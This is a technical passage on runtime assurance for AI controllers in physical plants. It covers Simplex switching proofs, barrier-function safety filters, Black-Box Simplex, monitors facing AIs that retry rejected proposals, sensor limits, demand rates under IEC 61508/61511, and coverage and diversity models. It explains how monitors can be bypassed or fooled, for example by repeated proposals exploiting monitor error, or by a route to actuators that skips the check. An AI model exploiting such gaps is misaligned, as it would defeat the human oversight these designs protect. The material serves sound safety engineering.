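The *state* of a system is the set of quantities that determine what it can do next, such as a car's speed and its distance from a wall. Engineers first mark out the *admissible* states, in which no harm has happened. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that this is not enough, because harm may already be unavoidable in some admissible states. If a car is two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour, it has not hit anything yet, but no controller could prevent the crash.

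A state is *recoverable* if the backup can keep the system admissible from then on. If the backup brakes the car at *a* metres per second squared, a car travelling at *v* metres per second needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. Its state is recoverable if the wall is at least that far away. At 20 metres per second, with braking at 8 metres per second squared, that distance is 25 metres. A parked car is also in a recoverable state, as is an aircraft that can circle in clear air until someone fixes the problem.

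A set of states is *invariant* under a controller if a system that starts in the set stays in it for as long as that controller is in charge. The car's recoverable states form an invariant set under full braking. As the car brakes, its distance to the wall and the distance it needs to stop shrink by the same amount, so if it had enough room when it began to brake, it has enough until it stops.

School physics is enough to calculate the recoverable set for a car approaching a wall. Hobbs and colleagues note that for a complex machine, the available methods may not work at all, or may find a set much smaller than the true one. A set that is too small is still safe to use, but the monitor will take control from the AI earlier than necessary.

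### The switching rule and its proof

Let *S* be a set of admissible states that is invariant under the backup controller. In each control cycle, the monitor calculates the state that the AI's command would lead to. If that state is in *S*, the monitor passes the command to the plant. Otherwise, it sends the backup's command.

The proof uses no facts about the AI. Suppose the system is in *S* now. If the monitor passes the AI's command, the next state is in *S*, because the monitor checks this before passing the command. If the monitor rejects the command, the backup acts from a state in *S*, and the next state is in *S* because the set is invariant under the backup. A system that starts in *S* therefore stays in *S* in every cycle, and every state in *S* is admissible.

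Slagel and colleagues, at NASA, have checked a version of this proof by computer. Slagel and colleagues allow for a monitor that checks the system only at intervals, and their general result leaves an engineer with three things to show about a particular system:

- The system starts in a safe condition, from which either the AI may continue or the backup can take over.
- Nothing the AI does between two checks can cause harm, and whenever the monitor's test fails, the system is in a condition that the backup can handle.
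- The backup keeps the system safe from every such condition, for as long as it runs.

They applied the result to a drone that follows another drone and must not get too close. They assumed only that both drones stay between a minimum and a maximum speed. While working through the proof, they found that it also required the interval between checks to be no longer than the follower takes to brake from its maximum speed to its minimum. Finding such conditions is one practical benefit of a formal proof, since a designer relying on intuition might have chosen a monitor that checks less often.

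### The threshold for the tank

Suppose the solvent tank still overflows at 300 cm but now fills much faster, with the level rising by 2 cm a second when the inlet is fully open and the pump is stopped. The backup closes the inlet valve, which takes 5 seconds. The signal from the level sensor arrives 1 second late, the monitor checks it every 0.5 seconds, and the reading may be wrong by up to 3 cm.

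If the valve starts to close when the true level is 290 cm, and liquid enters at the full rate until the valve is shut, the level rises another 10 cm and just reaches the brim. With the inlet fully open, 290 cm is therefore the edge of the recoverable set. The monitor has to act earlier than that because its information is late and imprecise. The level may rise by 2 cm while the signal is on its way and by 1 cm before the next check, and the reading may be 3 cm too low. The threshold is

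300 − 2 × (5 + 1 + 0.5) − 3 = 284 cm.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives a general description of the same method, which shrinks the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the system can change and the time between checks.

The calculation's only margin is in how it treats the closing valve. A valve that closes steadily lets in half as much liquid while it closes as the calculation assumes, so the level would rise by 5 cm instead of 10 cm and the threshold could be 289 cm. The owner would need evidence of how the valve closes before using those 5 cm. The table shows how high the liquid would rise, if the walls were tall enough, when one figure is wrong and the monitor still acts at 284 cm.

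| What the owner assumed | What actually happens | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| All five figures | All are correct | 300 cm |
| The level rises by at most 2 cm a second | A second feed line opens, and it rises by 3 cm a second | 306.5 cm |
| The valve closes in 5 seconds | The valve is stiff and takes 8 seconds | 306 cm |
| The monitor checks every 0.5 seconds | The computer is overloaded and checks every 2 seconds | 303 cm |
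| The reading is within 3 cm | The sensor has drifted and reads 8 cm too low | 305 cm |
| The sensor works | It sticks at 200 cm | The monitor never acts |

A monitor can perform much worse on a real machine than in the model used for its proof. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) required a delivery robot to stay within 1 metre of its path. They reversed the main controller's steering and relied on a monitor and verified backups to keep the robot within that limit. The monitor predicted the robot's state one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, the robot strayed at most 0.98 metres. In a more realistic simulator, with wheel slip and sensor noise, the same rule let it stray by up to 3.3 metres. On the real robot, the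 worst deviation was 11.4 metres.

The proof assumes a robot whose wheels never slip and which responds to commands at once. To compensate for slip and delay in the real robot, Jäger and colleagues made the monitor look further ahead. With a look-ahead of 10 steps, the robot still broke the limit in some tests, by up to 11 cm, while with 15 steps it stayed within 0.69 metres of its path on every circular track. They found these look-ahead lengths by trial and error, so the proof does not cover them. They also tested a neural-network controller on an urban track with a look-ahead of 12 steps. The robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path in all three runs, but this was a mild test of the monitor because the backup had to take over only about once per run. The better remedy, which they propose as future work, is to add wheel slip and delays to the model and redo the proof.

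### Adjusting a command instead of switching controllers

A switch gives the AI full control until the last moment and then takes it all away. The alternative is a *safety filter*, which changes the AI's command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe. Most such filters use a *control barrier function*, written *h*, which measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the edge and negative outside.

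If the tank's valve could respond at once, *h* could simply be 300 cm minus the level. The filter allows a command only if

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The inequality means that the margin may shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left. With α at 0.1 per second, the level may rise by 2 cm a second at 280 cm, by 1 cm a second at 290 cm, and not at all at 300 cm. If the AI asks for full flow at 290 cm, the filter gives it half. Because the margin can lose at most a fixed proportion of itself each second, it never reaches zero.

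*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) states the standard definition. Suppose the state *x* changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *B*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the command. Then *h* is a control barrier function if in every state the available commands can satisfy

∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *B*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)).

The left side is d*h*/d*t* written in terms of the command. On the right, α can be any continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, the simplest being multiplication by a positive number. In each cycle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to the AI's among those that satisfy the inequality.

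The hard part is making sure that such a command always exists. The real valve takes 5 seconds to close, so at 299 cm with the inlet wide open, no command can prevent an overflow. The barrier function must therefore leave room for the liquid that will enter while the valve closes. If the valve closes at a steady speed from an opening *q*, where 0 is shut and 1 is fully open, another 5*q*² cm will enter. This amount has the same role as the car's stopping distance. The designer can use *h* = 300 − level − 5*q*², with the speed of the valve as the command. Even when *h* is zero, closing the valve at full speed keeps *h* from falling further.

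In larger systems, the safety condition and the actuator limits may conflict in less obvious ways. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, derive conditions that guarantee in advance that the filter has a solution, but only for linear systems. Where no such guarantee exists, Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a backup controller in case the filter finds no solution.

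Disturbances weaken the guarantee but don't remove it. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays inside a somewhat larger set than the designer intended. In the tank with the simple barrier function, an unmeasured leak that raises the level by 0.2 cm a second could push the level at most 2 cm past the limit if the pump is running and can remove the excess, so the designer would set the limit 2 cm lower. Hobbs and colleagues describe a stricter option, in which the filter allows only commands that satisfy the inequality for every disturbance up to a stated size.

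They also compared switching with filtering on a simulated vehicle heading for an obstacle. The switch went abruptly from full acceleration to full braking, while the filter intervened more gradually and kept slightly further from the limit. Such abrupt changes can wear out actuators and alarm passengers. But the filter needs more computing, and Jäger and colleagues warn that it can also cause rapid fluctuations near the edge of the safe set, where small changes in the measured state turn the restriction on and off. A switch is probably better for a tank with one valve because it is easier to verify. A filter makes more sense where frequent interruptions would ruin the work. Hobbs and colleagues cite the Robotarium, a laboratory where outside users upload code to drive small robots. A filter prevents collisions, so the operators do not have to verify each user's program.

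### Checking the backup's plan instead of the backup

The switching rule needs a backup that engineers have verified in advance, and for a group of aircraft that is very difficult. *Black-Box Simplex* removes this requirement. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, check each plan that the backup produces instead of the program that produces it. Every control cycle has four steps:

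1. The AI proposes a command.
2. The unverified backup adds further commands that are meant to bring the system to a condition in which it can stay.
3. A trusted checker simulates the whole plan. It accepts the plan only if every state along the way is admissible and the system can then repeat the last command forever without harm.
4. If the checker accepts the plan, it stores it and sends the first command, which is the AI's, to the plant. If it rejects the plan or runs out of time, it sends the next command from the plan it stored earlier.

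For the tank, a plan might hold the valve at the AI's chosen opening for half a second, then close it and keep it closed. The checker would calculate how high the level would get.

The proof assumes that the system starts with a safe plan stored. After each step, the rest of that plan is still safe from the new state, and the checker replaces it only with another plan that has passed the test. The system therefore always has a safe plan to follow, even if the AI and the backup both fail in the same cycle. A checker that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one about when the AI stays in control. It does so throughout if it always proposes commands from which recovery is possible, and if the backup always finds a safe plan when one exists and the checker accepts it.

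Their first case study simulated robots that start around a circle and cross to the opposite side. The researchers deliberately weakened the backup by cutting its calculations short. With seven robots, the backup produced a plan in which two paths crossed. The checker rejected it, and the robots followed the stored plan to safety. With 12 robots, the checker overrode the AI 10 times. All the robots reached their targets, and the closest pair came within 1.724 units of each other, where the minimum allowed was 1.7.

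The second study simulated F-16 fighters flying towards one another across a circle, with neural networks for collision avoidance as the backup. The networks came from a system designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft.

| Aircraft | Closest approach with the neural networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex (limit 1,500 ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
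| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The four-aircraft result shows that the checker can also reduce unnecessary interference. The networks alone sent the aircraft on wide detours, but Black-Box Simplex let them fly almost straight. The calculations were fast enough to be practical, and the flight simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft.

These results support the logic of the design more than its readiness for use. The checker predicted the flights with the same model that then simulated them, so its predictions were unlikely to be wrong. A slight gust would erase a margin of half a foot among 15 fighters. Mehmood and colleagues can allow for such uncertainty by having the checker calculate all the states that a plan might lead to. They showed with seven robots that this takes about 2 milliseconds, but they did not do it for the aircraft. A plan that must stay safe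 in every possible gust would also need more room, so the checker would override the AI more often.

### When the AI can try again

Many newer AI planners propose another action if the monitor rejects the first, or generate dozens and use whichever one it accepts. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (September 2026), Wan, Xie and colleagues worked out what a monitor must guarantee in that case. Their answer applies to any source of proposals, including one that searches for the monitor's mistakes.

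These proofs begin with a *no-bypass rule*. The plant carries out the AI's proposal only if it belongs to a set of actions that the monitor has permitted, and otherwise the backup takes over. The AI must have no other route to the actuators. If it has one even occasionally, the accident rate again depends on how often the AI chooses badly, and nobody has an upper limit for that. The rule covers information as well as wiring. A monitor that skips its check whenever the AI reports high confidence creates a bypass, because a faulty AI might always report high confidence. However, a monitor can safely use the AI's suggestions to remove actions from the permitted set.

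Testing proposals one at a time can fail. Suppose the AI can send solvent to any of ten tanks, and all ten are already too full. Each tank has its own noisy level sensor, so the monitor's test of any one tank wrongly permits filling 5% of the time. The AI proposes one tank after another until the monitor accepts one. The chance that the monitor accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 tanks it is 92%. The AI does not have to be malicious for this to happen, because such planners normally retry after a rejection.

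Those figures assume that the sensors' errors are independent. If the errors always occurred together, retrying would make no difference. If no two ever occurred together, the chances would add up to 50% for ten tanks. An owner who does not know how the errors are related has to plan for the sum.

The solution is for the owner to limit the chance that the set of permitted actions contains any unsafe action. Here "unsafe" includes any action that would leave the backup unable to recover. The monitor works out the whole set before the AI chooses. Wan and colleagues prove that the chance of the set containing an unsafe action equals the risk from the worst possible AI. The plant can execute an unsafe proposal only if the permitted set contains one, and if it does, an AI that knew the plant's true state could pick it. With ten tanks, the monitor could keep the total risk to 5% by allowing each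 test at most a 0.5% chance of error.

The theorem shows that a sound set of actions is necessary and sufficient to limit the risk of executing an unsafe proposal, whatever the AI does. Such a set is not necessary for avoiding accidents, because an action that nobody can show to be safe may still be harmless.

For a whole period of operation, Wan and colleagues show that

probability of harm ≤ Γ + Σε + η.

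Γ is the chance that the true state of the plant ever falls outside the monitor's estimated range. Σε is the sum, over all the checks, of the chance that the monitor's calculation permits an action that is unsafe somewhere in that range. η is the chance that the evidence from the design stage fails, for example because the backup does not work as its designers proved it would. The bound stays the same if someone retrains or replaces the AI halfway through a run. This strengthens the case for letting an AI keep learning in service, provided that nobody changes the estimator, the monitor or the backup.

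The middle term grows with every check. A monitor that checks twice a second makes 63 million checks a year, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of error per check would add 6 percentage points to the yearly bound. Wan and colleagues recommend removing the term. If the monitor always applies a fixed calculation that permits only actions safe for every state in the estimated range, ε is zero and only the estimate of the state is statistical. The classic Simplex switch and the barrier filter both work this way. They are special cases of the theorem in which the monitor can observe the plant's state exactly.

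### When the monitor cannot see the whole state

Real sensors leave some doubt about the state, and Wan and colleagues prove that no monitor can fully overcome it. Suppose an action is safe in one state and unsafe in another. Let *r* be the highest acceptable chance of permitting the action in the unsafe state, and let β be the chance of refusing it in the safe one. Let δ measure how well the available observations distinguish the two states, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if nobody could confuse them. Then

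*r* + β + δ ≥ 1.

The monitor can respond differently to the two states only to the extent that its observations differ, so its chance of permitting the action is at most δ higher in the safe state than in the unsafe state.

In one example, a tank's only level sensor may have stuck at 200 cm. The readings are the same whether the level is 200 cm or 299 cm, so δ is 0. If the monitor must permit a fully open inlet no more than 1% of the time when the tank is nearly full, it must also refuse one at least 99% of the time when the tank has plenty of room. Better software cannot lower that minimum, but a second sensor that raised δ to 0.9 would lower it to 9%. Better sensors therefore let the AI do more work at the same risk.

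Despite this result, a plant with imperfect sensors may still be able to run safely. The owner can rule out the dangerous state at the design stage, for instance by supplying the tank from a vessel too small to overfill it. The monitor can also restrict the AI to actions that are safe in both states, such as letting in a trickle that the pump can always remove. If no such action exists, the backup has to take over.

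Wan and colleagues prove theorems but report no trials, and they leave the choice of safe actions and the proof of the backup to others. Their results apply only to a single monitor on a single path to the actuators. A plant with several monitors on different valves would need further work, because the actions one monitor permits can affect whether those permitted by another are safe.

### What every such proof assumes

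The proofs differ in what they require of the backup and the sensors, but all of them depend on facts about the equipment that mathematics cannot supply:

- The model of the plant must be correct, or at least must include everything the plant can really do. On the tank, this means that the level never rises faster than 2 cm a second. A new pump or a wider pipe would invalidate the proof even if nobody touched the AI or the monitor.
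- Sensor errors and delays must stay within known limits. An engineer can get these from the data sheet and regular calibration of a level sensor. If the monitor's information comes from a neural network that interprets camera images, there may be no limit that anyone can defend.
- The actuators must work, and as fast as the proof assumes.
- The backup, or the stored plan, must work from the state in which it takes over. It must also do no other harm. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a robot physically attached to another machine, where a sudden recovery manoeuvre could damage one or both.

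Hobbs and colleagues also say that runtime assurance should not replace all confidence in the main controller. The proofs hold for any controller, but only while their assumptions hold, and the controller's behavior affects how often safety depends on those assumptions. A well-behaved AI would rarely bring the tank near 284 cm, so a stiff valve might go unnoticed until the next maintenance check. If a badly behaved AI reached the threshold every hour, the tank would overflow the first time it did so after the valve became stiff.

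## Calculating accident rates when an AI drives the plant

In the boiler example, an unchanged relief valve gave much less protection once a faulty AI placed a demand on it every day. The general rule is:

accident rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand.

Suppose a plant's old controller lets the process reach the trip point 0.1 times a year (once in ten years), and the shutdown system fails on one such demand in 1,000. The accident rate is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 a year, or one accident in 10,000 years. An AI then replaces the old controller and causes two demands a year. The shutdown system is unchanged, and the AI cannot damage it because the two share no sensor, valve or power supply. But the AI calls on it twenty times as often as the old controller did, so the accident rate rises to 2 × 0.001 = 0.002 a year, or one accident in 500 years.

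### When misbehaviour is only a reliability problem

Winther and Fredriksen view a misbehaving AI behind an independent safety function as a reliability problem, but this is true only if demands on the safety function are rare enough. They assume that the old control system does not activate it "more often than is acceptable", but their safety argument does not require the owner to show the same for the AI. The highest acceptable demand rate is the target accident rate divided by the safety function's probability of failure on demand. If the target is one accident in 10,000 years and the shutdown system fails once in 1,000 demands, the limit is 0.1 demands a year from all causes, including the AI, pump failures and operator errors. If the shutdown system failed only once in 100,000 demands, the plant could tolerate ten demands a year, and even a fairly bad AI would be only a reliability problem.

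Shutdowns cost money, so no owner would keep an AI that stopped the plant every week. But an owner might well put up with two unplanned shutdowns a year if the AI saved enough fuel. Commercial pressure therefore limits the demand rate, but possibly to a level far above the rate assumed in the safety case.

The owner could measure the AI's demand rate instead. A tester needs about 3/*p* failure-free trials to show with 95% confidence that the probability of failure per trial is no more than *p*. Showing that the AI causes no more than 0.1 demands a year therefore takes about 30 years of operation without a demand, or one year at 30 similar plants. Showing an accident rate of one in 10,000 years directly would take 30,000 years. A large company could therefore measure the demand rate, but the safety argument would then rely partly on the AI, and the count would start again if the developers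 retrained the AI or the operating conditions changed.

### What IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 assume about demands

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main standards for electronic protective systems: IEC 61508, which applies across industries, and IEC 61511, its version for process plants. A protective system receives at most one demand a year in *low-demand* operation and more than one in *high-demand* operation. In *continuous* operation, the safety function is part of normal control, so a dangerous failure can cause an accident without a separate demand. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) and uses a different measure for rare demands than for frequent ones.

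| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

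The figure at the bottom of the right-hand column, one dangerous failure in a billion hours, is the lowest rate anyone may claim. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives owners the same limit for a high-integrity system in high-demand or continuous operation.

The measure changes because of the way hardware fails. Suppose a shut-off valve sticks once in 500 years on average, and technicians test it every year. A stuck valve stays unnoticed for half a year on average, so the chance that it is stuck at any given moment is 1/500 × 1/2, or 0.001. If demands are rare, the technicians will usually find the stuck valve before a demand does. If demands come every week, a demand will almost always find it first, and the yearly test hardly helps. The accident rate then levels off at about one in 500 years, the rate at which the valve sticks. For a valve that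 sticks at rate λ, with a test every *T* years and demands arriving at random at rate *d*,

accident rate = λ[1 − (1 − e^(−*dT*))/(*dT*)].

For small *d* this is almost exactly *d* × λ*T*/2, the simple product. At two demands a year it gives one accident in about 880 years, while the product gives one in 500. The product therefore overstates the accident rate for valves that stick between tests. It is correct for protection that fails on a fixed share of demands even when the hardware works, for instance because its logic mishandles certain patterns of pressure. The examples below use the product for that reason, and because frequent demands may wear the valve out faster.

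If an AI raises the demand rate on the shutdown system from 0.1 to 2 per year, the system moves from low-demand to high-demand operation. The owner then has to restate the system's claimed reliability in failures per hour, even though the equipment has not changed.

IEC 61511 limits the safety credit that an owner may claim for a control system that does not itself meet the standard. The owner may not assume that the system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If part of the system also serves as a layer of protection, such as an override that closes a valve early, the owner may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for that layer. If a failure of the control system starts the hazardous sequence of events, the owner may count only one further layer inside that system.

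The 0.1 demands a year in the opening example is close to the standard's figure of once in 11 years. That figure is the lowest rate an owner may assume, and it isn't evidence that a particular controller achieves it. Conventional controllers have decades of plant records behind them. Using the same number for a new AI would assume, without justification, that it performs as well.

### Limiting demands without trusting the AI

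The simplest way to cap the demand rate is to use a shutdown that only a person can reset. After a trip, a latch holds the plant in its safe state until somebody goes to the equipment and releases it. The AI cannot cause another demand until then, so the number of resets limits the number of demands it can cause.

The delay alone is not enough, because even if each restart took a day, an AI that tripped the plant as soon as it regained control could cause nearly 365 demands a year. The owner also needs a rule about what happens after a trip, for example that the old controller runs the plant until engineers have found out what the AI did and corrected it. In the strictest version, the AI loses control for good after its first trip. The calculation then needs no assumptions about the AI, because however badly it behaves, it adds only one demand over the plant's lifetime, and with it a chance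 of an accident of at most 0.001. The old controller's two demands over 20 years would add 0.002, giving a total of 0.003, which corresponds to one accident in about 6,700 years.

This works only if people follow the rule. A shift team that resets the plant ten times in a week without asking why it keeps tripping has removed the cap. It would be safer if the latch itself disconnected the AI and someone outside the shift kept the key.

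A conventional monitor can limit demands with less disruption by handing control to the old controller before a trip, because only the excursions it misses reach the shutdown system. The monitor also needs a counter, because if the number of excursions is unlimited, even the small share it misses may be large. The table applies the shutdown system's failure probability of 0.001 to several arrangements. It counts only demands from the controller named, so the last three rows omit up to 0.1 demands a year from the time when the old controller stands in.

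| Arrangement | Demands on the shutdown system each year | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old controller | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 years |
| AI that causes two demands a year | 2 | 1 in 500 years |
| AI that causes a demand every day | 365 | 1 in 2.7 years |
| Any AI, disconnected for the rest of the year after one trip | At most 1 | 1 in 1,000 years |
| Any AI, disconnected after 12 excursions in a year, with a monitor that misses 1 in 10 | At most 1.2 | 1 in 830 years |
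| The same, with a monitor that misses 1 in 100 | At most 0.12 | 1 in 8,300 years |

Under IEC 61511, the most an owner can claim for a monitor built as ordinary control equipment is that it misses one excursion in ten. With 12 excursions a year, that is not enough to come near the original accident rate, so the owner has to build the monitor as a protective system.

The two rows with a monitor also depend on two assumptions that may be false: that the monitor misses the same share of excursions whatever the AI does, and that the shutdown system is no more likely to fail when the monitor has just failed.

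### Why coverage depends on the controller

Coverage here means the fraction of hazardous situations that a monitor detects and resolves, not a range of operation as in ASTM's drone standard. Suppose a monitor resolves 99% of easy situations, such as a slow rise in level, but resolves no hard ones, such as a sudden surge from two feed lines at once. In a given period, the AI creates 100 easy situations and one hard one. If there is no other protection when the monitor fails, the expected number of accidents is 100 × 0.01 + 1 = 2.

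The developers then retrain the AI, and in the next period it creates only ten easy situations and three hard ones. Without a monitor, it would now have 13 accidents instead of 101, so the AI by itself is much safer. With the monitor, the expected number of accidents is 10 × 0.01 + 3 = 3.1.

| | Original AI | Retrained AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy situations | 100 | 10 |
| Hard situations | 1 | 3 |
| Coverage of the monitor | 98% | 76% |
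| Accidents without the monitor | 101 | 13 |
| Accidents with the monitor | 2 | 3.1 |

An owner who measured 98% coverage with the original AI and applied it to the retrained one would expect about 0.26 accidents, a twelfth of the true figure. The harm comes from the two additional hard situations, which are easy to miss because of the much larger improvement on easy ones. A fall in coverage is not dangerous in itself. If retraining had removed 90 easy situations and left the single hard one, coverage would have dropped to 90%, but accidents would have fallen too, to 1.1.

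Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, give the general theory. A checker's coverage is an average over the errors that the main component makes, so it has no value until someone says which component the checker is watching. Let θ be the chance that the component fails in a given situation, and *c* the chance that the checker catches the failure. Averaged over all situations,

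probability of an undetected failure = mean θ × (1 − mean *c*) − Cov(θ, *c*).

If the component tends to fail where the checker is weak, the covariance is negative and the true risk is higher than the first term suggests. Popov and Strigini point out that normally nobody knows even the sign of the covariance, so the first term can't safely be used as either an upper or a lower limit. They conclude that a change to the main component is certain to help only if it removes some failures and adds none. Retraining a neural network rarely guarantees this. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call it "illusory" to multiply a hazard rate by a separately measured coverage, and observed the effect in a driving simulation.

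Testers often estimate coverage by planting faults in the main component and counting how many the checker catches. Popov and Strigini accept this for hardware faults from cosmic radiation, because a stronger dose of the same radiation produces the same mix of faults faster. For design faults, they find no reason to believe that planted ones resemble real ones, and in a new setting the coverage could in principle be anything from zero to 100%. It is hard to see what a representative planted fault would be in a neural network.

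A coverage figure from trials with a particular AI includes hidden credit for that AI's tendency to create easy situations. For an owner who takes no credit for the AI, the relevant figure is the lowest coverage in any kind of situation the AI could create. In the example that figure is zero, because the worst AI would create only hard situations, and the monitor would contribute nothing to the claim. The proofs about switching thresholds avoid this problem because they show that the backup can recover from every state in which it might have to take over.

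### Why failure probabilities cannot simply be multiplied

Bloomfield and Rushby object to multiplying the failure probabilities of two neural networks. Their objection also applies to conventional channels, and two models from the 1980s explain why. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews both models.

In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a model in which separate teams write two programs for the same job without communicating, so that neither team's mistakes influence the other's. Some demands are harder to handle than others, and both programs face the same ones. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, a typical program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard demand, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 1% × 10% of demands, or one in 1,000. Both fail on 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in 10,000. Multiplying the two programs' failure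 rates would give one in a million, which is a hundred times too low. The rates can't simply be multiplied because if one program fails, the demand must be hard, and the other program then has a 10% chance of failing too.

In general, let θ(*x*) be the chance that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on demand *x*. For a randomly chosen demand,

probability that both fail = (mean θ)² + Var(θ).

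The variance is zero only if every demand is equally hard. Littlewood and colleagues work through a case with five possible demands and four possible programs, in which a single program fails with probability 0.0058 and both programs in a pair fail with probability 0.0037. If failures were independent, the probability for a pair would be 0.0058 squared, or 0.000034. The second program removes only about a third of the failures. An experiment by Knight and Leveson also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently.

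Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that must work in different ways, for example with different programming languages or methods of testing. Each way of working then has its own hard demands:

probability that both fail = mean θ_A × mean θ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

If the demands that are hard for one channel are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two channels fail together less often than they would if they failed independently. This is a good reason to pair a computer that calculates the level from pressure with a mechanical float. But a project can't yet put a number on this benefit in its safety case, because estimating the covariance would take many programs of each kind, and a real project has one of each.

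An AI in control makes matters worse because it influences which demands occur. In the example with 1% hard demands, an AI that raised the share to 10% would make each channel fail on one demand in 100 and both channels fail together on one in 1,000. Both figures are ten times higher, although the channels are the same and the total number of demands may be too.

For hardware, engineers usually allow for shared causes with a *beta factor*, β, the share of one channel's failures that also disable the other. If two similar channels each fail on a fraction *p* of demands, both fail on about

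β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

With *p* at 0.001 and β at 5%, the result is 0.000051, or about one demand in 20,000. Almost all of it comes from the shared causes. The IEC 61508 checklist for estimating β gives values between 0.5% and 10%, depending on factors such as separation, diversity and maintenance. Plain multiplication would be roughly right in this example only if β were well below 0.1%.

The same reasoning applies to the monitor in the earlier table that misses one excursion in 100. Suppose 5% of the shutdown system's failures have a cause that also disables the monitor, such as a technician miscalibrating both sensors. Both then fail in about 6 of every 100,000 excursions instead of 1. With 12 excursions a year, that means one accident every 1,400 years instead of one every 8,300.

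### A simple channel that may be perfect

Multiplication is valid again, in a different form, if one channel is so simple that it may have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, took this idea from the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. The reactor's main protection system had about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim credibly that it had no faults, so assessors asked for a failure probability no worse than 0.001. The secondary system was hardwired and did much less. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel *possibly perfect*, where "perfect" means that it will never fail critically because of a design fault, however long it operates.

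Let *p*_A be the chance that the complex channel, A, fails on a demand, and *p*_B the chance that the simple channel, B, is not perfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume, very pessimistically, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Both channels can then fail only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design and is the same for every demand. It therefore gives no information about whether A will fail on this one, and the assessor may multiply:

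probability that both fail ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B.

Hard demands do not upset this result, because *p*_B is not a rate of failure. The difficulty moves to the assessor, who does not know either number and may have one doubt that affects both. If A fails in testing, for instance, the assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the safety requirements, and B's designers worked from the same ones. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a term *C* and assume that the system is certain to fail if they prove justified. The bound becomes approximately

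*C* + *P*_A × *P*_B,

where the capital letters stand for the assessor's estimates. They suggest 0.00001 for *C*, which matches a limit that British nuclear regulators recommend for claims about common causes. With *P*_A at 0.001 and *P*_B at 0.01, the result is 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000 demands. The simple channel has made the claim fifty times stronger, although the assessor is only 99% sure that it is perfect. Further effort on the channels soon stops paying. If both estimates improved to 0.0001, their product would be one in 100 million, but *C* would hold the total at about one in 100,000.

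Two later approaches require the assessor to estimate less. Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo replace *C* with statements of confidence and advise assessors to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% sure that *p*_A is below 0.0001 and 90% sure that *p*_B is below 0.0001 can be 85% sure that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues consider a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose chance of failure may be above zero but is too small to matter in practice.

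If the AI is given no credit, the failure probability that can be claimed depends on where the AI is. Suppose the AI is channel A, perhaps a neural network that recognises dangerous conditions and can trip the plant. Giving it no credit means setting *P*_A to 1, which leaves *C* + *P*_B, or about one in 100 with the figures above. The AI may well prevent accidents, but it adds nothing to the claim. To claim one failure in 1,000 demands, the assessor would have to be about 99.9% sure that channel B, the simple channel, is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of *P*_B from 0.01 down to 0.0001 credible.

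More often the AI is the controller, and both protective channels are conventional. The accident rate is then at most

demand rate × (*C* + *P*_A × *P*_B).

At two demands a year this comes to one accident in 25,000 years, which is better than the old controller achieved with a single shutdown system. But *P*_A may not hold when the AI drives the plant, because testers measured it on the mix of demands they expected, and the AI may produce a different mix. A perfect channel handles every demand, so the mix does not affect it. An assessor who doubts *P*_A can therefore set it to 1 here as well and rely on *C* + *P*_B.

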